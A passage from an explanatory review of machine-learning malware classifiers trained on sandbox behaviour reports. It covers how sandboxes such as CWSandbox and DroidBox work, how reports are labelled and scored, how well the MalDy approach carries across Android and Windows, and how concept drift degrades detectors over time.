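# Malware classifiers trained on sandbox reports: how well they carry over to other platforms, new families and later years

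## Sandboxes, behavioural reports and the classifiers trained on them

Malware is software written to do harm, for example to steal passwords or encrypt a victim's files for ransom. Behavioural malware detection tries to recognise it by what it does when it runs. Researchers take many thousands of programs known to be malicious or harmless and run each one in a sandbox, a controlled and usually virtual machine that records the program's actions. They then train a classifier, a statistical model that sorts items into groups, to tell the records of malicious programs from those of harmless ones.

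In laboratory tests, classifiers trained on sandbox reports commonly catch more than 90% of malware with few false alarms. They do much worse on real computers, where *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured a detection rate of about 17%. Accuracy also drops on kinds of malware absent from the training data and on programs that appeared after it was collected. Researchers disagree about the main cause. Malware changes, so old training data becomes outdated. Programs may also behave differently in a sandbox than on a real machine, and some of the high laboratory scores came from test files that were easier to classify than those a security product encounters.

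### Static and dynamic features

Static features are properties that a tool reads from a program file without running it, such as byte sequences or the permissions an Android app requests. Dynamic features come from a trace, the sequence of actions recorded during one run.

Traditional static detection uses signatures, which are patterns that a human analyst picks out of known malicious files so that a scanner can find them in others. *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012) points out that no signature can exist for a threat nobody has analysed yet, and that malware authors can automatically turn one program into many different-looking files. In 2008 the antivirus company McAfee received an average of 12,300 new samples a day.

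Packing is one way to hide a program's code from static analysis. A packer compresses or encrypts the code and attaches a short routine that restores it in memory when the program starts. A static tool that opens the packed file finds the routine and a block of scrambled bytes. Obfuscation, more broadly, rewrites code so it works as before but is harder to read, for instance by jumping to addresses that the program calculates only while running.

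Neither trick hides much from someone who watches the program run. A packed program has to unpack itself before it can do anything, and an ordinary program has to call the operating system to open a file or contact a server. A sandbox can record those calls. *MalDy* (Karbab and Debbabi, 2018), a system that applies one method to reports from different platforms, uses behavioural reports for this reason. But running every file takes far more computing time than reading it, and some malware checks for a sandbox and does nothing suspicious if it finds one.

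### What happens to a file in a sandbox

An office worker who receives an attachment called invoice.exe might pass it to the security team, who would submit it to a sandbox. One well-documented sandbox is CWSandbox, which Willems, Holz and Freiling designed for Windows and described in *Toward Automated Dynamic Malware Analysis Using CWSandbox* (2007). Egele and colleagues explain in detail how it works.

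CWSandbox first loads invoice.exe and its libraries into memory in a suspended state, before any of their code runs. It then modifies the Windows API, the functions that programs call to create files, change settings or open network connections. It overwrites the first five bytes of each function with a jump to its own monitoring code, known as a hook. When invoice.exe later calls the function that creates a file, the hook records the call and the file name, executes the instructions it displaced, and lets the original function finish. CWSandbox places the same hooks in every new process that invoice.exe starts, so the sample can't avoid monitoring by launching a second program. It also removes its own components from the list of running processes in case the sample looks for them.

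Most malware keeps running for as long as the computer does, so the sandbox has to stop it at some point. *Does Every Second Count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) measured when commercial sandboxes do this, using a harmless probe program that sent a message to the team's server every ten seconds. Within a month 32 sandboxes had analysed it, and 23 of them ran it exactly once, for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes. When the same team ran 100,000 samples, 98% of the code blocks that executed at all did so within the first two minutes, so stopping a run then loses little of the code that a longer run would execute. But the runs executed only about 10% to 40% of a program's code, so even a report on a long run covers only part of what the program could do.

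### DroidBox, ThreatAnalyzer and VirusTotal

Much of the Android research relies on DroidBox, a free sandbox. Lantz (2011) announced its first version. DroidBox runs an app in a modified emulator, a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer, and logs file access, network traffic, encryption, text messages and phone calls. It also marks private data, such as the contact list, and records when marked data leaves the app through the network, a file or a text message.

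The DroidBox project page gives instructions for Android 4.1.2, a version from 2012. According to the page, the tool automates little beyond installing and starting an app. An app may never run its malicious code if it receives no input after it opens. Karbab and Debbabi therefore added MonkeyRunner, which in their set-up sent random taps and other input to the screen. Because the input is random, two runs of the same app can produce different reports.

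The Windows sandbox CWSandbox became a commercial product, later called GFI Sandbox and ThreatAnalyzer, according to ThreatTrack Security's *ThreatTrack Releases Its Next-Generation Malware Analysis Sandbox* (2016). Studies that use the sandbox usually describe their samples as Win32, after the Windows programming interface. ThreatTrack Security says ThreatAnalyzer can run files on physical as well as virtual machines, to guard against malware that looks for signs of virtualisation.

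VirusTotal is a service that scans submitted files with dozens of antivirus engines. In 2017 it also began to pool sandbox reports, starting with those of HABO, a system from the Chinese company Tencent that covers Windows, Linux and Android (VirusTotal, 2017). By late 2019 the pool had more than ten partners, and it is still growing. In October VirusTotal added a sandbox for current Apple computers (*Introducing macOS Mirage*, 2026). VirusTotal's own sandboxes include Windows 7 and 10 and Android 4.4, 8 and 13 (*In-house Sandboxes*).

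The stored reports matter for research on older malware because a malicious program often stops working once its remote server disappears, so a sample from 2018 will not behave today as it did then. To study behaviour from 2018, Kaya and colleagues used archived reports from HABO and VirusTotal's own sandbox on about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs.

### What a behavioural report contains

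The invented fragment below imitates the style of a ThreatAnalyzer report on invoice.exe.

```
<create_file path="C:\Users\anna\AppData\Roaming\upd.exe"/>
<set_value key="HKEY_CURRENT_USER\Software\Microsoft\Windows\CurrentVersion\Run"
           name="Updater" data="C:\Users\anna\AppData\Roaming\upd.exe"/>
<create_process path="C:\Users\anna\AppData\Roaming\upd.exe"/>
<connect host="203.0.113.7" port="443"/>
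```

The program copies itself under a new name and writes an entry in the registry, the Windows database of settings, which makes the copy start whenever the user logs in. It then launches the copy, which contacts a server. A DroidBox report on a malicious puzzle game might include these lines, also invented:

```
"accessedfiles": {"12": "/data/data/com.example.puzzle/shared_prefs/a.xml"},
"dexclass":  {"3.1": {"type": "dexload", "path": "/data/app/com.example.puzzle-1.apk"}},
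"dataleaks": {"4.7": {"sink": "Network", "tag": "TAINT_IMEI"}},
"sendsms":   {"5.2": {"number": "5550100", "message": "JOIN 7"}}
```

Here the game reads a settings file, loads code while running, sends the phone's identification number over the network and texts a number that might charge the owner. Windows and Android reports share little vocabulary. VirusTotal's *Files Behaviour*, the specification for its reports, has shared fields for files, processes and network traffic, but it has Windows-only fields for registry keys and Android-only fields for items such as launched app screens.

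A single line in a report rarely shows whether a program is malicious. Many benign programs start at login, and many benign apps load code as they run, so a classifier has to use the combination of lines.

### From report to verdict

Classifiers take numbers as input, so the report must first be converted into numbers. The simplest method, called bag of words, counts how often each word occurs. Software can also count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, to keep some of the word order. The counts go into a long list called the feature vector, where each word or n-gram has a fixed position. For any given file, most positions hold a zero.

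Raw counts give too much weight to routine actions, since almost every Windows program loads the same system libraries. A common correction, TF-IDF, multiplies each count by a measure of rarity:

weight of *w* = (count of *w* in this report) × log( *N* / (1 + *n*) )

*N* is the number of reports in the collection and *n* is the number that contain *w*. In a collection of 10,000 reports, a word found in 9,999 of them gets a weight of log 1, which is zero. A word found in only 99 gets log 100, or about 4.6, for every occurrence. Other designs feed the ordered sequence of actions to a neural network instead of counting words.

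During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the known labels as closely as possible. The finished model turns the vector for invoice.exe into a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, the verdict is "malicious".

Reaching that verdict is called detection. Family attribution is the further task of naming the malware family, which *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines as a collection of malicious files from the same source code. The name helps people clean up infections, because members of a family tend to behave alike. Results on the two tasks should be read separately, because researchers can test attribution on malware alone, and such a test doesn't measure false alarms on harmless software.

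### Where the labels come from

An analyst may need hours or days to examine one sample by hand, so researchers with 100,000 samples count antivirus votes on VirusTotal, where 34 of 72 engines might flag a typical file. They have to choose how many votes are enough to call a file malicious. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of Android apps, recommends four, and *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) uses the same number. Kaya and colleagues require more than five. *EMBER2024* (2025) requires five engines with no known business relationship, because some products license their engine from another company and repeat its vote. It accepts a file as benign only if no engine flags it in a second scan at least 30 days after the first submission.

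The votes don't always show whether a file is malicious. *AndroTruth* (2025), which collected Android malware from experts' technical reports, found that more than 42 engines flagged even the hardest-to-detect samples of the Cookiethief family, while some Gigabud samples got no votes and would be labelled benign by a vote count. Many other files are borderline samples, which only some engines flag. VirusTotal's announcement of macOS Mirage describes a password stealer that 6 of 76 engines detected. This file would be labelled malware with a threshold of five votes but benign with a threshold of ten.

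Family names are even less consistent, because each company invents its own. Joyce and colleagues illustrate this with a fictitious scan in which six engines correctly identify one family but call it Andromeda, Androm, Gamarue or Wauchos. Two more engines give no family, and another wrongly names Zbot. *AVClass2* (Sebastián and Caballero, 2020) introduced a free tool of the same name that processes such lists automatically. The tool splits every label into its parts, replaces known aliases with one standard name and discards uninformative words such as "malicious". It then ranks the remaining terms by how many engines used them. If it has the right aliases on file, it counts six votes for Andromeda and one for Zbot in this example.

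Some malware gets no family name, and Kaya and colleagues tag it as generic malware. The names that labelling tools do assign can be wrong. On two collections of malware with known families, ClarAVy, a newer labelling tool, was 8 and 12 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier tool, which must therefore have mislabelled or missed at least that share of the files.

### How researchers score a detector

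Take an invented test with 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign programs.

| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign programs | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

- Recall, also called the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of malware that the detector catches: 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign programs that it flags by mistake: 90 / 9,000 = 1%.
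- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 900 / (900 + 90) = 90.9%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 90.5%.

Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign programs, so a true-positive rate (TPR) means little without the false-positive rate (FPR). Many studies set the threshold at the score that exactly 1% of the benign programs reach, then report the share of malware that scores at or above it. This figure, the TPR at 1% FPR, is 90% in the example and would be 1% for random guessing.

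F1 also depends on how common malware is in the test. Suppose the same detector, with the same two error rates, examines a million programs of which 1,000 are malicious. It still catches 900, but it now flags 9,990 harmless programs too. Precision falls to about 8% and F1 to about 15%, while the TPR at 1% FPR is still 90%. Karbab and Debbabi report F1 and Kaya and colleagues report TPR at 1% FPR, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

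### The behavioural detector in a security product

On an endpoint (a real user's computer or phone), a behavioural detector runs after several other defences. Vendors keep the details secret, so Kaya and colleagues reconstructed the usual sequence from the public documentation of VMRay, Palo Alto Networks and Kaspersky.

When invoice.exe arrives, the product first checks it against blocklists of known malicious files and against signatures. These methods are fast, and their matches are rarely wrong. If they are inconclusive, a machine-learning model examines the file's static features. Together, these checks are enough to classify most files, and the product blocks the malicious ones before they can run.

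A file that the product has not yet classified as safe or malicious runs if the user opens it. The behavioural detector starts only once the file is running, and it has to use the trace from the user's own machine, because sending the file to a sandbox first would keep the user waiting too long. If invoice.exe is malicious, the infection has already begun, but the product can still stop the damage from spreading by quarantining the program, deleting its files or alerting an administrator.

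The behavioural detector therefore receives files that tend to be harder to classify than average. The mix of files also changes over time. A new malware family may pass the static checks until the vendor writes a signature for it or retrains the static model. After that, the behavioural detector rarely receives files from that family.

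## The view that one behavioural method works on every platform

Windows and Android reports share so little vocabulary that researchers used to choose a separate set of features for each. MalDy (Karbab and Debbabi, 2019) was an attempt to avoid that work by treating any report as plain text and letting a learning algorithm find which words matter. The same design scored well on reports from an Android sandbox and a Windows one.

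Karbab and Debbabi's results are good evidence that their method works on more than one platform, but weaker evidence that a trained detector does, because they trained new models for each platform. They never tested an Android-trained model on Windows reports, and no published study appears to have done so. The closest experiments use program files instead of sandbox reports. In the most direct of these, a Windows-trained detector was nearly useless on Linux until it was trained on some Linux examples.

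### Choosing features by hand

Before MalDy existed, Jang, Yun and colleagues (2016) moved a behavioural method from Windows to Android in *Andro-profiler*, doing much of the work by hand. They borrowed the behaviour profile from earlier research on Windows malware. A profile consists of a set of objects, a set of operations and the links between them. This definition fitted Android well enough, but they still had to decide what the objects and operations were.

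The team inspected malware samples and chose three types of object: telephony, phone and network. The operations included texting a premium-rate number and sending out private data. Andro-profiler then compared each app's profile with a representative profile for every malware family, and its accuracy was above 98%.

Features can depend on the sandbox as well as the platform. Karbab and Debbabi point to two Android systems, StormDroid and DynaLog, whose designers selected different features because their execution environments differed. A team that selects features this way has to do it again whenever it changes its sandbox, even if it studies only Android.

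### How MalDy turns words into a verdict

MalDy assumes that malicious and benign programs behave differently and that the difference shows in the words of their reports. It also assumes that programs from the same malware family produce reports with similar words.

MalDy first splits a report into words and counts the n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words. With *n* = 2, the text `set_value key HKEY_CURRENT_USER` contains two, `set_value key` and `key HKEY_CURRENT_USER`. Longer n-grams can distinguish variants of an event that single words cannot, but there are far more of them, and a classifier needs a list of fixed length. MalDy has two ways to produce such a list.

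Feature hashing uses a function that turns any string into a number, always the same number for the same string. The remainder after division by the chosen length *L* gives the n-gram's position in the vector:

position of *w* = hash(*w*) mod *L*

If *L* is 8 and the hash of `sendsms` is 1,203, the remainder is 3, so each occurrence of `sendsms` adds one to position 3. The software needs no dictionary and can process new words, but two unrelated words may be assigned the same position.

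The alternative is TF-IDF, the rarity weighting described earlier. It multiplies a word's count by its inverse document frequency (idf), log( *N* / (1 + *n*) ), where *n* of the *N* reports contain the word. Take two tiny invented reports:

```
A (malicious): dexload sendsms sendsms
B (benign):    dexload accessedfiles accessedfiles accessedfiles
```

If these two reports were the whole collection, the formula would fail, giving every word a weight of zero or less. The word `dexload` occurs in both reports, so its idf would be log(2/3), or about −0.41. The other two words, including `sendsms`, occur in one report each, so their idf would be log(2/2), which is zero.

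The formula works as intended on larger collections. Suppose A and B belong to a set of 1,000 reports, where 499 contain `dexload`, 49 contain `sendsms` and 799 contain `accessedfiles`.

| Word | idf | Count in A | Weight in A | Count in B | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dexload | log(1000/500) = 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| sendsms | log(1000/50) = 3.00 | 2 | 5.99 | 0 | 0 |
| accessedfiles | log(1000/800) = 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 |

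Under either method, MalDy then divides each vector by its length so that a long report doesn't outweigh a short one. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For A it is √(0.69² + 5.99²) = 6.03, which gives a final vector of (0.11, 0.99, 0). B has length 0.96 and final vector (0.72, 0, 0.69). Text messages dominate A's vector, while B's three file accesses carry slightly less weight than its single `dexload`.

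The vectors go to six standard learning algorithms. Four build decision trees, which classify a report through a series of yes-or-no questions. CART grows one tree, while random forests, extremely randomised trees and XGBoost combine many. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier compares a report with the most similar training reports. A support vector machine (SVM) fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

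For each algorithm, MalDy tries a range of settings on 90% of the reports set aside for building models. It keeps the settings and the decision threshold that score best on the other 10%. It then joins several tuned models into an ensemble, which decides by majority vote:

verdict = sign( *w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂ + … )

Each *C* is one model's vote, +1 for malicious or −1 for benign, and all the weights *w* are equal. A tie counts as malicious.

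If the detection ensemble classifies a report as malicious, MalDy passes it to a second group of ensembles, each of which checks for one known family. If none finds a match, MalDy labels the program an unknown threat, and if several do, it picks the most probable family. An analyst can therefore add a new family by training one more ensemble, without changing the others.

### Results on Android and Windows

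Karbab and Debbabi ran three collections of Android malware (Malgenome, Drebin and Maldozer) through DroidBox and added 30,000 benign apps from two public archives. For Windows, ThreatTrack Security supplied 20,000 ThreatAnalyzer reports on malware from 15 families. The scores below are the best F1 for each collection, in percent.

| Collection | Malicious reports | Families | Detection, hashing | Detection, TF-IDF | Attribution |
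|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malgenome (Android) | 1,000 | 10 | 99.62 | 100.0 | 93.78 |
| Drebin (Android) | 5,000 | 10 | 99.61 | 100.0 | 87.71 |
| Maldozer (Android) | 20,000 | 20 | 93.39 | 92.86 | 78.30 |
| Win32 | 20,000 | 15 | not tested | not tested | 95.43 |

The Windows result is the main evidence for portability. Nobody chose features for Windows, and the models were trained on 2,000 reports, a tenth of the collection, and tested on the other 18,000. Even with 200 training reports, the SVM ensemble reached an F1 of 87%. Speed is not an obstacle either, since most of the ensembles needed about 0.03 seconds per report on a single processor core.

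*Automated Ransomware Behavior Analysis* (2019) compares three methods for finding the Windows log entries that distinguish an infected machine. TF-IDF, which weights words, performed best in tests on seven ransomware attacks, including WannaCry.

The Android scores fall as the collections grow, and on Maldozer the best hashed detector flagged 5.86% of the benign apps, against about 0.3% on the other two sets. The attribution column reports the best of twelve combinations of algorithm and vector for each collection, and the best combination is different each time. CART with TF-IDF scored highest on Malgenome, with 93.78, but scored only 48.07 on Maldozer. A user who has to choose before seeing the test results would do better with XGBoost and hashing, which scored 89.75, 84.01 and 78.30 on the Android sets and 94.86 on Win32. Those scores are still respectable, and they come from one fixed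 design used on both platforms.

The paper's text overstates some of the results in its tables. According to the conclusion, detection F1 is over 94% on all three Android collections and attribution is above 90%. But in the tables, the best detector on Maldozer reached 93.39%, and attribution passed 90% only on Malgenome. The introduction also swaps the hashed scores for Malgenome and Drebin, which differ by only 0.01.

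### A portable method and a transferable model

A method is portable if someone can apply it to a new kind of report without redesigning it. A trained model is transferable if it keeps working on the new reports with little or no retraining. MalDy is portable, but Karbab and Debbabi don't claim that its trained models are transferable. In their description, the user trains a model on one set of reports and applies it to new reports of the "same type".

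The evidence for a portable detection method comes only from Android. The abstract presents MalDy as a portable framework for both detection and attribution, but the researchers had no benign Windows reports, so on Windows they could test only attribution. The Windows result therefore doesn't show how often MalDy would flag an ordinary installer that writes registry keys and launches a second process, and the rate of such false alarms determines whether a detector is usable.

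The study also used only one sandbox for each platform. Running the same apps in DroidBox and a second Android sandbox could have shown how much a change of sandbox reduces performance on the same platform. The different "execution environments" mentioned in the abstract are therefore two environments that differ in both platform and sandbox.

Splitting the reports at random into building and test halves also helped MalDy's scores, because both halves came from the same families and years. A temporal split would have tested MalDy on later malware. The choice of families matters as well, since a set of 10 to 20 named families leaves out malware that is hard to assign to a family.

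### Two vocabularies

The sample reports in the MalDy paper show why a model trained on one platform has so little to work with on the other. These lines come from the ThreatAnalyzer sample:

```
<open_key key="HKEY_CURRENT_USER\Software\Microsoft\Windows NT\...\Layers"/>
<enum_processes apifunction="Process32First" quantity="84"/>
```

The first opens a registry key and the second lists the running processes. The DroidBox sample contains entries such as these:

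```
"/data/com.macte.JigsawPuzzle.Romantic/shared_prefs/com.apperhand.global.xml"
"path": "/data/app/com.km.installer-1.apk", "type": "dexload"
```

In the Android lines, an app reads a settings file and loads code from another app's package. These lines share no words with the Windows ones.

Longer reports do share a few words, but the matches can be accidental. Counting any unbroken run of letters, digits and underscores as a word, the invented reports on invoice.exe and the puzzle game in the previous section contain 29 and 31 different words. They share three, `path`, `data` and `7`. In the Windows report `data` introduces the content of a registry entry, while in the Android report it names a folder. The 7 is part of a network address in one report and part of a text message in the other.

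A TF-IDF model turns each report into a vector with positions only for the words in its training reports. If a model trained on Android reports received the report on invoice.exe, only a handful of positions would be nonzero. Most Windows programs, malicious or not, would produce similar, nearly empty vectors.

Feature hashing hides the problem because it gives every word a position in the vector, even if the word was absent from the training data. The vector for invoice.exe would therefore have nonzero entries, but `create_process` might fall on the position that `sendsms` occupied during training. The model would then score the launch of a process as if it were the sending of a text message, and the software would return a meaningless verdict without reporting an error.

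Some words don't carry over even within a platform. A name like `com.apperhand.global.xml` could help a classifier recognise other apps that contain the same component. Such words can raise the score in a random split, but they don't help with malware written by someone else.

### Training on one system and testing on another

Manikandaraja, Aaby and Pitropakis (2023), in *Rapidrift*, state the usual view that features for Windows malware cannot be applied to Android or PDF malware, so each type needs its own dataset. Using raw bytes may avoid this problem, because every program file consists of them. *Binary-30K* (2025) provides files from several platforms for such research, but only 0.55% are for Android, compared with 58% for Windows and 28% for Linux.

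*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) has the clearest test of a trained detector. Canale trained a neural network on the raw bytes of Windows programs and then tested it on Linux programs. The result is reported as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

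The Windows model had an AUC of 0.69 on Linux files and detected no malware at a 1% false-positive rate. Further training on Linux files raised its AUC to 0.988, but a network trained only on Linux files reached 0.997. Training on Windows files first therefore gave no advantage over training on Linux files alone, at least where enough Linux data was available.

*EMBER2024* compares one static classifier trained on six file formats together with six separate classifiers, one for each format. The full feature set has 2,568 numbers per file, but most describe the structure of Windows programs, and only 696 apply to Android, Linux and PDF files. The separate classifier had the higher AUC for every format. The gap was largest for Android apps, where the pooled model reached 0.973 and the Android model 0.987, so pooling roughly doubled the chance of ranking a benign app above a malicious one. The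 pooled model was trained on 208,000 labelled Android apps, so this comparison tests sharing a model between platforms, which is a milder test than moving a model to a platform absent from its training data.

One result, however, favours the pooled model. On the dataset's 256 malicious Android apps that no antivirus engine flagged at first, it had a lower AUC (0.870 against 0.910) but a much larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.76 against 0.24). The second measure depends heavily on how many false alarms appear among the highest-scored files. It is hard to know how much weight this result deserves, because there are so few malicious apps and the large difference is unexplained.

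An experiment on images of malware gave a more encouraging result. In *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis*, Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues (2026) turned each byte of a file into a grey pixel. They then trained an encoder, a network that converts each image into a short list of numbers, to give images of the same family similar lists. They trained it on MalNet-Images-Tiny and tested it on MalImg, a set of Windows malware. An image's nearest neighbour among the other test images belonged to the same family in 88.5% of cases, compared with 94.0% for an encoder trained on MalImg itself.

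The images in *MalNet* (2021) come from the compiled code of Android apps, and *Image-Based Malware Type Classification on MalNet-Image Tiny* (2026) confirms this for the smaller version. The researchers describe both collections in their test as Windows malware, so they apparently ran an Android-to-Windows test without realising it.

The test shows that a way of representing files can carry over from Android to Windows, but it does not demonstrate a working detector. The system still needs labelled Windows samples for comparison to name a family, and the experiment included no benign files. The encoder also started from weights learned on ordinary photographs, so some of its ability to match textures may not come from training on Android malware.

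Domain adaptation techniques reduce the difference between two sources of data so that one model can work on both. *One Space, Two Views* (2026) tests a form of domain adaptation within Android, where the two sources are the app file and the behavioural report. A language model turns both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that should be close together for similar texts. A classifier is then trained on one source and tested on the other.

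With the language model unmodified, the classifier's AUC was only between 0.60 and 0.75. Training the language model to place each app near its own report, together with training on malware labels, raised the AUC to 0.975 from files to reports and 0.993 from reports to files. For families absent from training, the figures were 0.913 and 0.974. Most of the gain remained when the language model was trained only to match apps to their reports, without malware labels.

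This is promising for connecting two vocabularies, but it requires matched pairs. An app is naturally paired with its own report, but a Windows report can seldom be paired with an Android report because most malware exists for only one of the two systems.

### Describing actions instead of words

Another way to connect the platforms is to translate both kinds of report into a common list of actions before training. Actions such as writing a file or contacting a server make sense on any computer, and the shared fields in VirusTotal's reports already cover such actions. But some of the most informative actions on one platform have no counterpart on the other. Of the three object types in Andro-profiler, only the network has an obvious equivalent on a desktop computer. A Windows report may contain dozens of registry changes, which have no equivalent on a phone.

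Ransomware suits this approach better than most malware, since it has to read and overwrite files wherever it runs. *SHIELD* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) monitors ransomware through changes to the structures that organise files on a disk. Windows, Linux and macOS all record each file's size, dates and location, though under different names. Raz and colleagues argue that describing these structures in common terms would make it possible to describe ransomware behaviour in the same way across operating systems. Their best classifier separated malicious from benign disk activity with 97.29% accuracy, but they built and tested it only on ext4, a Linux file system.

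The detector in *Crypto-ransomware detection using machine learning models in file-sharing network scenario* (2022) came closer to a real transfer. It monitors traffic between office computers and a shared file server. The study used encrypted traffic from SMB, the protocol most Windows networks use to share files, so the researchers had to choose features that don't depend on the content of the messages. They then tested the model on ransomware samples that weren't in its training data, running on a network with NFS, a protocol common on Unix systems. They report that detection and the amount of data lost before an alarm were "similar", but give no figures. The test changed the file-sharing protocol but didn't involve malware written for another operating system.

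MalDy's designers returned to the subject in *SwiftR* (Karbab, Debbabi and Derhab, 2023), which covers "cross-platform ransomware fingerprinting" using neural networks on hybrid features. In this field, "cross-platform" can describe a design that users retrain for each system, as they do with MalDy, so the term alone does not show that a model trained on one system was used on another.

### The reply that the environment doesn't matter

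Karbab and Debbabi anticipate the objection that malware can recognise a sandbox's emulator and hide its behaviour. They answer that MalDy could use logs from real machines instead. A team could also switch to a sandbox that is harder to detect, since MalDy is "agnostic to the underlying execution environment".

This view is fair as a statement about the software, since MalDy accepts any text. The Win32 experiment also suggests that retraining can require little labelled data, as 200 reports were enough for a useful attribution model. If a team changes its sandbox and can run its old samples again, retraining may take little more than an afternoon of computing.

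The reply doesn't cover a model that is already trained. Reports from a new sandbox contain new words, and the team would need labelled reports that include them. Such labels are much harder to get on users' own computers, because somebody has to establish which of the recorded programs were malicious. The MalDy paper proposes logs from real machines as a source but doesn't test the method on them. Kaya and colleagues later tried a MalDy-style model on endpoints (see the section on sandboxes and real computers).

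MalDy's designers accept that the environment matters in one respect, because MalDy's accuracy depends on the quality of the reports, which it cannot measure. A short run may record too little, and random taps may fail to trigger an app's malicious code, in which case MalDy misses it.

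## The view that malware changes and classifiers go out of date

Many researchers think that a random split like MalDy's leaves out the main difficulty, which is that a detector is trained on existing programs but has to classify programs written later. Malware authors have good reason to make new programs look different, since a program that antivirus products block is of no use to them. A detector therefore starts to go out of date as soon as its training ends.

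Strong evidence supports this view for Android detectors that use static features. In large tests, their F1 scores fell by about 40% or more within a few years. There is less evidence for detectors that use behavioural reports, and an early study of Windows sandbox reports found no steady decline.

### How malware changes

*Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) points out that machine learning assumes a stationary population, meaning that future programs statistically resemble the training programs. It describes three ways malware breaks this assumption. Malware writers add functions and fix bugs, as other programmers do. A new compiler or library can alter the finished file even if the writer's own code stays the same. Packers can scramble each copy of a program differently.

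### Three kinds of distribution shift

A detector estimates how likely a program is to be malicious, given its features. Singh and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to show what this probability depends on:

P(malicious | features) = P(features | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(features)

One kind of shift is a change in the inputs, P(features). *Towards an Understanding of the Misclassification Rates of Machine Learning-based Malware Detection* (Alruhaily, Bordbar and Chothia, 2017) describes an example in Windows malware. A 2014 variant of the FakeAV family opened its internet connection with the Windows function `InternetOpenW`, while older variants used `InternetOpenA`. The two functions differ only in how they encode text. The new variant was as malicious as the old ones, but the study's two detectors caught only 29% and 12% of its samples.

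The share of programs that are malicious, P(malicious), can also change. Suppose that half of all malicious programs and 5% of benign ones write a certain registry entry. If 10% of programs are malicious, the chance that a program with this entry is malicious is 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.045), or 53%. If only 1% are malicious and programs behave as before, the chance falls to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0495), or 9%.

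Finally, the link between input and label can change because a feature takes on a new meaning. Many harmless Android apps contact googletagmanager.com, the address of a Google tool for tracking and advertising. The address became a useful sign of malware when the Dnotua family, most of whose apps contain it, started to spread.

The three kinds overlap, because a change in the share of malware also changes the link, as the registry example shows. Researchers commonly call all of them concept drift when they build up over time.

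### TESSERACT's rules for a fair test

To measure drift, researchers need a test that imitates the passage of time. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues proposed one in *TESSERACT* (2018), and an overlapping team, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), later repeated the work on a larger scale. The method has three rules:

- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- The malware and the benign programs in each test period must come from the same period.
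- The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in real use, which the team put at about 10% for Android.

The rule about matching periods keeps a classifier from learning to separate old apps from new ones instead of malicious apps from benign ones. This can happen when the malware in a collection is older than the benign apps, because the older malware can't use functions that Android introduced later.

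Kan and colleagues applied the rules to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They mainly tested Drebin, a detector from the 2014 project that also produced the malware collection of that name. Drebin uses a support vector machine to classify apps by static features such as permissions, function calls and web addresses. The team compared a temporal split with ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into ten parts and tests on each after training on the other nine. The table gives Drebin's F1 scores.

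| Test design | 10% malware in training and test | 90% malware in training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2018 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

The two errors compound. Correcting only the share of malware lowers the score by 0.13 and correcting only the dates lowers it by 0.18, but correcting both lowers it by 0.51, from 0.98 to 0.47. But breaking a rule doesn't always raise a detector's score. When the malware and benign apps came from different periods, Drebin scored 0.30, below its score in the realistic test.

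### The area-under-time score

A single F1 score for four years hides when the detector failed. Kan and colleagues therefore compute F1 separately for each month and summarise the results as the area under time (AUT). For *N* months with scores F₁, F₂, … F*ₙ*, the score is the average height of the line that joins them:

AUT = 1 / (*N* − 1) × [ (F₁ + F₂)/2 + (F₂ + F₃)/2 + … + (F*ₙ*₋₁ + F*ₙ*)/2 ]

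For example, a detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.60 would have an AUT of 0.68. This is the mean of the three averages of neighbouring months, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.55. It differs from the plain mean of the monthly scores, 0.70, because the formula gives the first and last months half the weight of the others. A detector that scored 1 every month would have an AUT of 1.

The formula gives the same result if the months run in reverse, so you can't tell from an AUT of 0.68 whether a detector is getting worse. Kan and colleagues therefore also calculate the score over shorter periods. Drebin had an AUT of 0.50 over all 48 months. Its yearly scores were 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, so most of the loss came early. The decline was also uneven, with the score falling from 0.55 in the second-last quarter to 0.14 in the last.

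Most of Drebin's errors were missed malware. Averaged over the four years in the same way, its precision was 0.75 but its recall only 0.39. DeepDrebin, a neural network that used the same features, did somewhat better in the second year, but its AUT was almost the same, at 0.49. The more modern learning algorithm therefore did little to slow the decay.

All these results concern Android. The 2018 paper warned against drawing conclusions about Windows malware without further experiments. Kan and colleagues later ran case studies on Windows programs and PDF files and found that drift was less pronounced there.

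### New features or new frequencies

New malware might escape a detector because it contains features that were not in the detector's training data, such as a new encryption library, or familiar features in new proportions. In *Is It Overkill?* (2023), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. They call the first feature-space drift and the second data-space drift.

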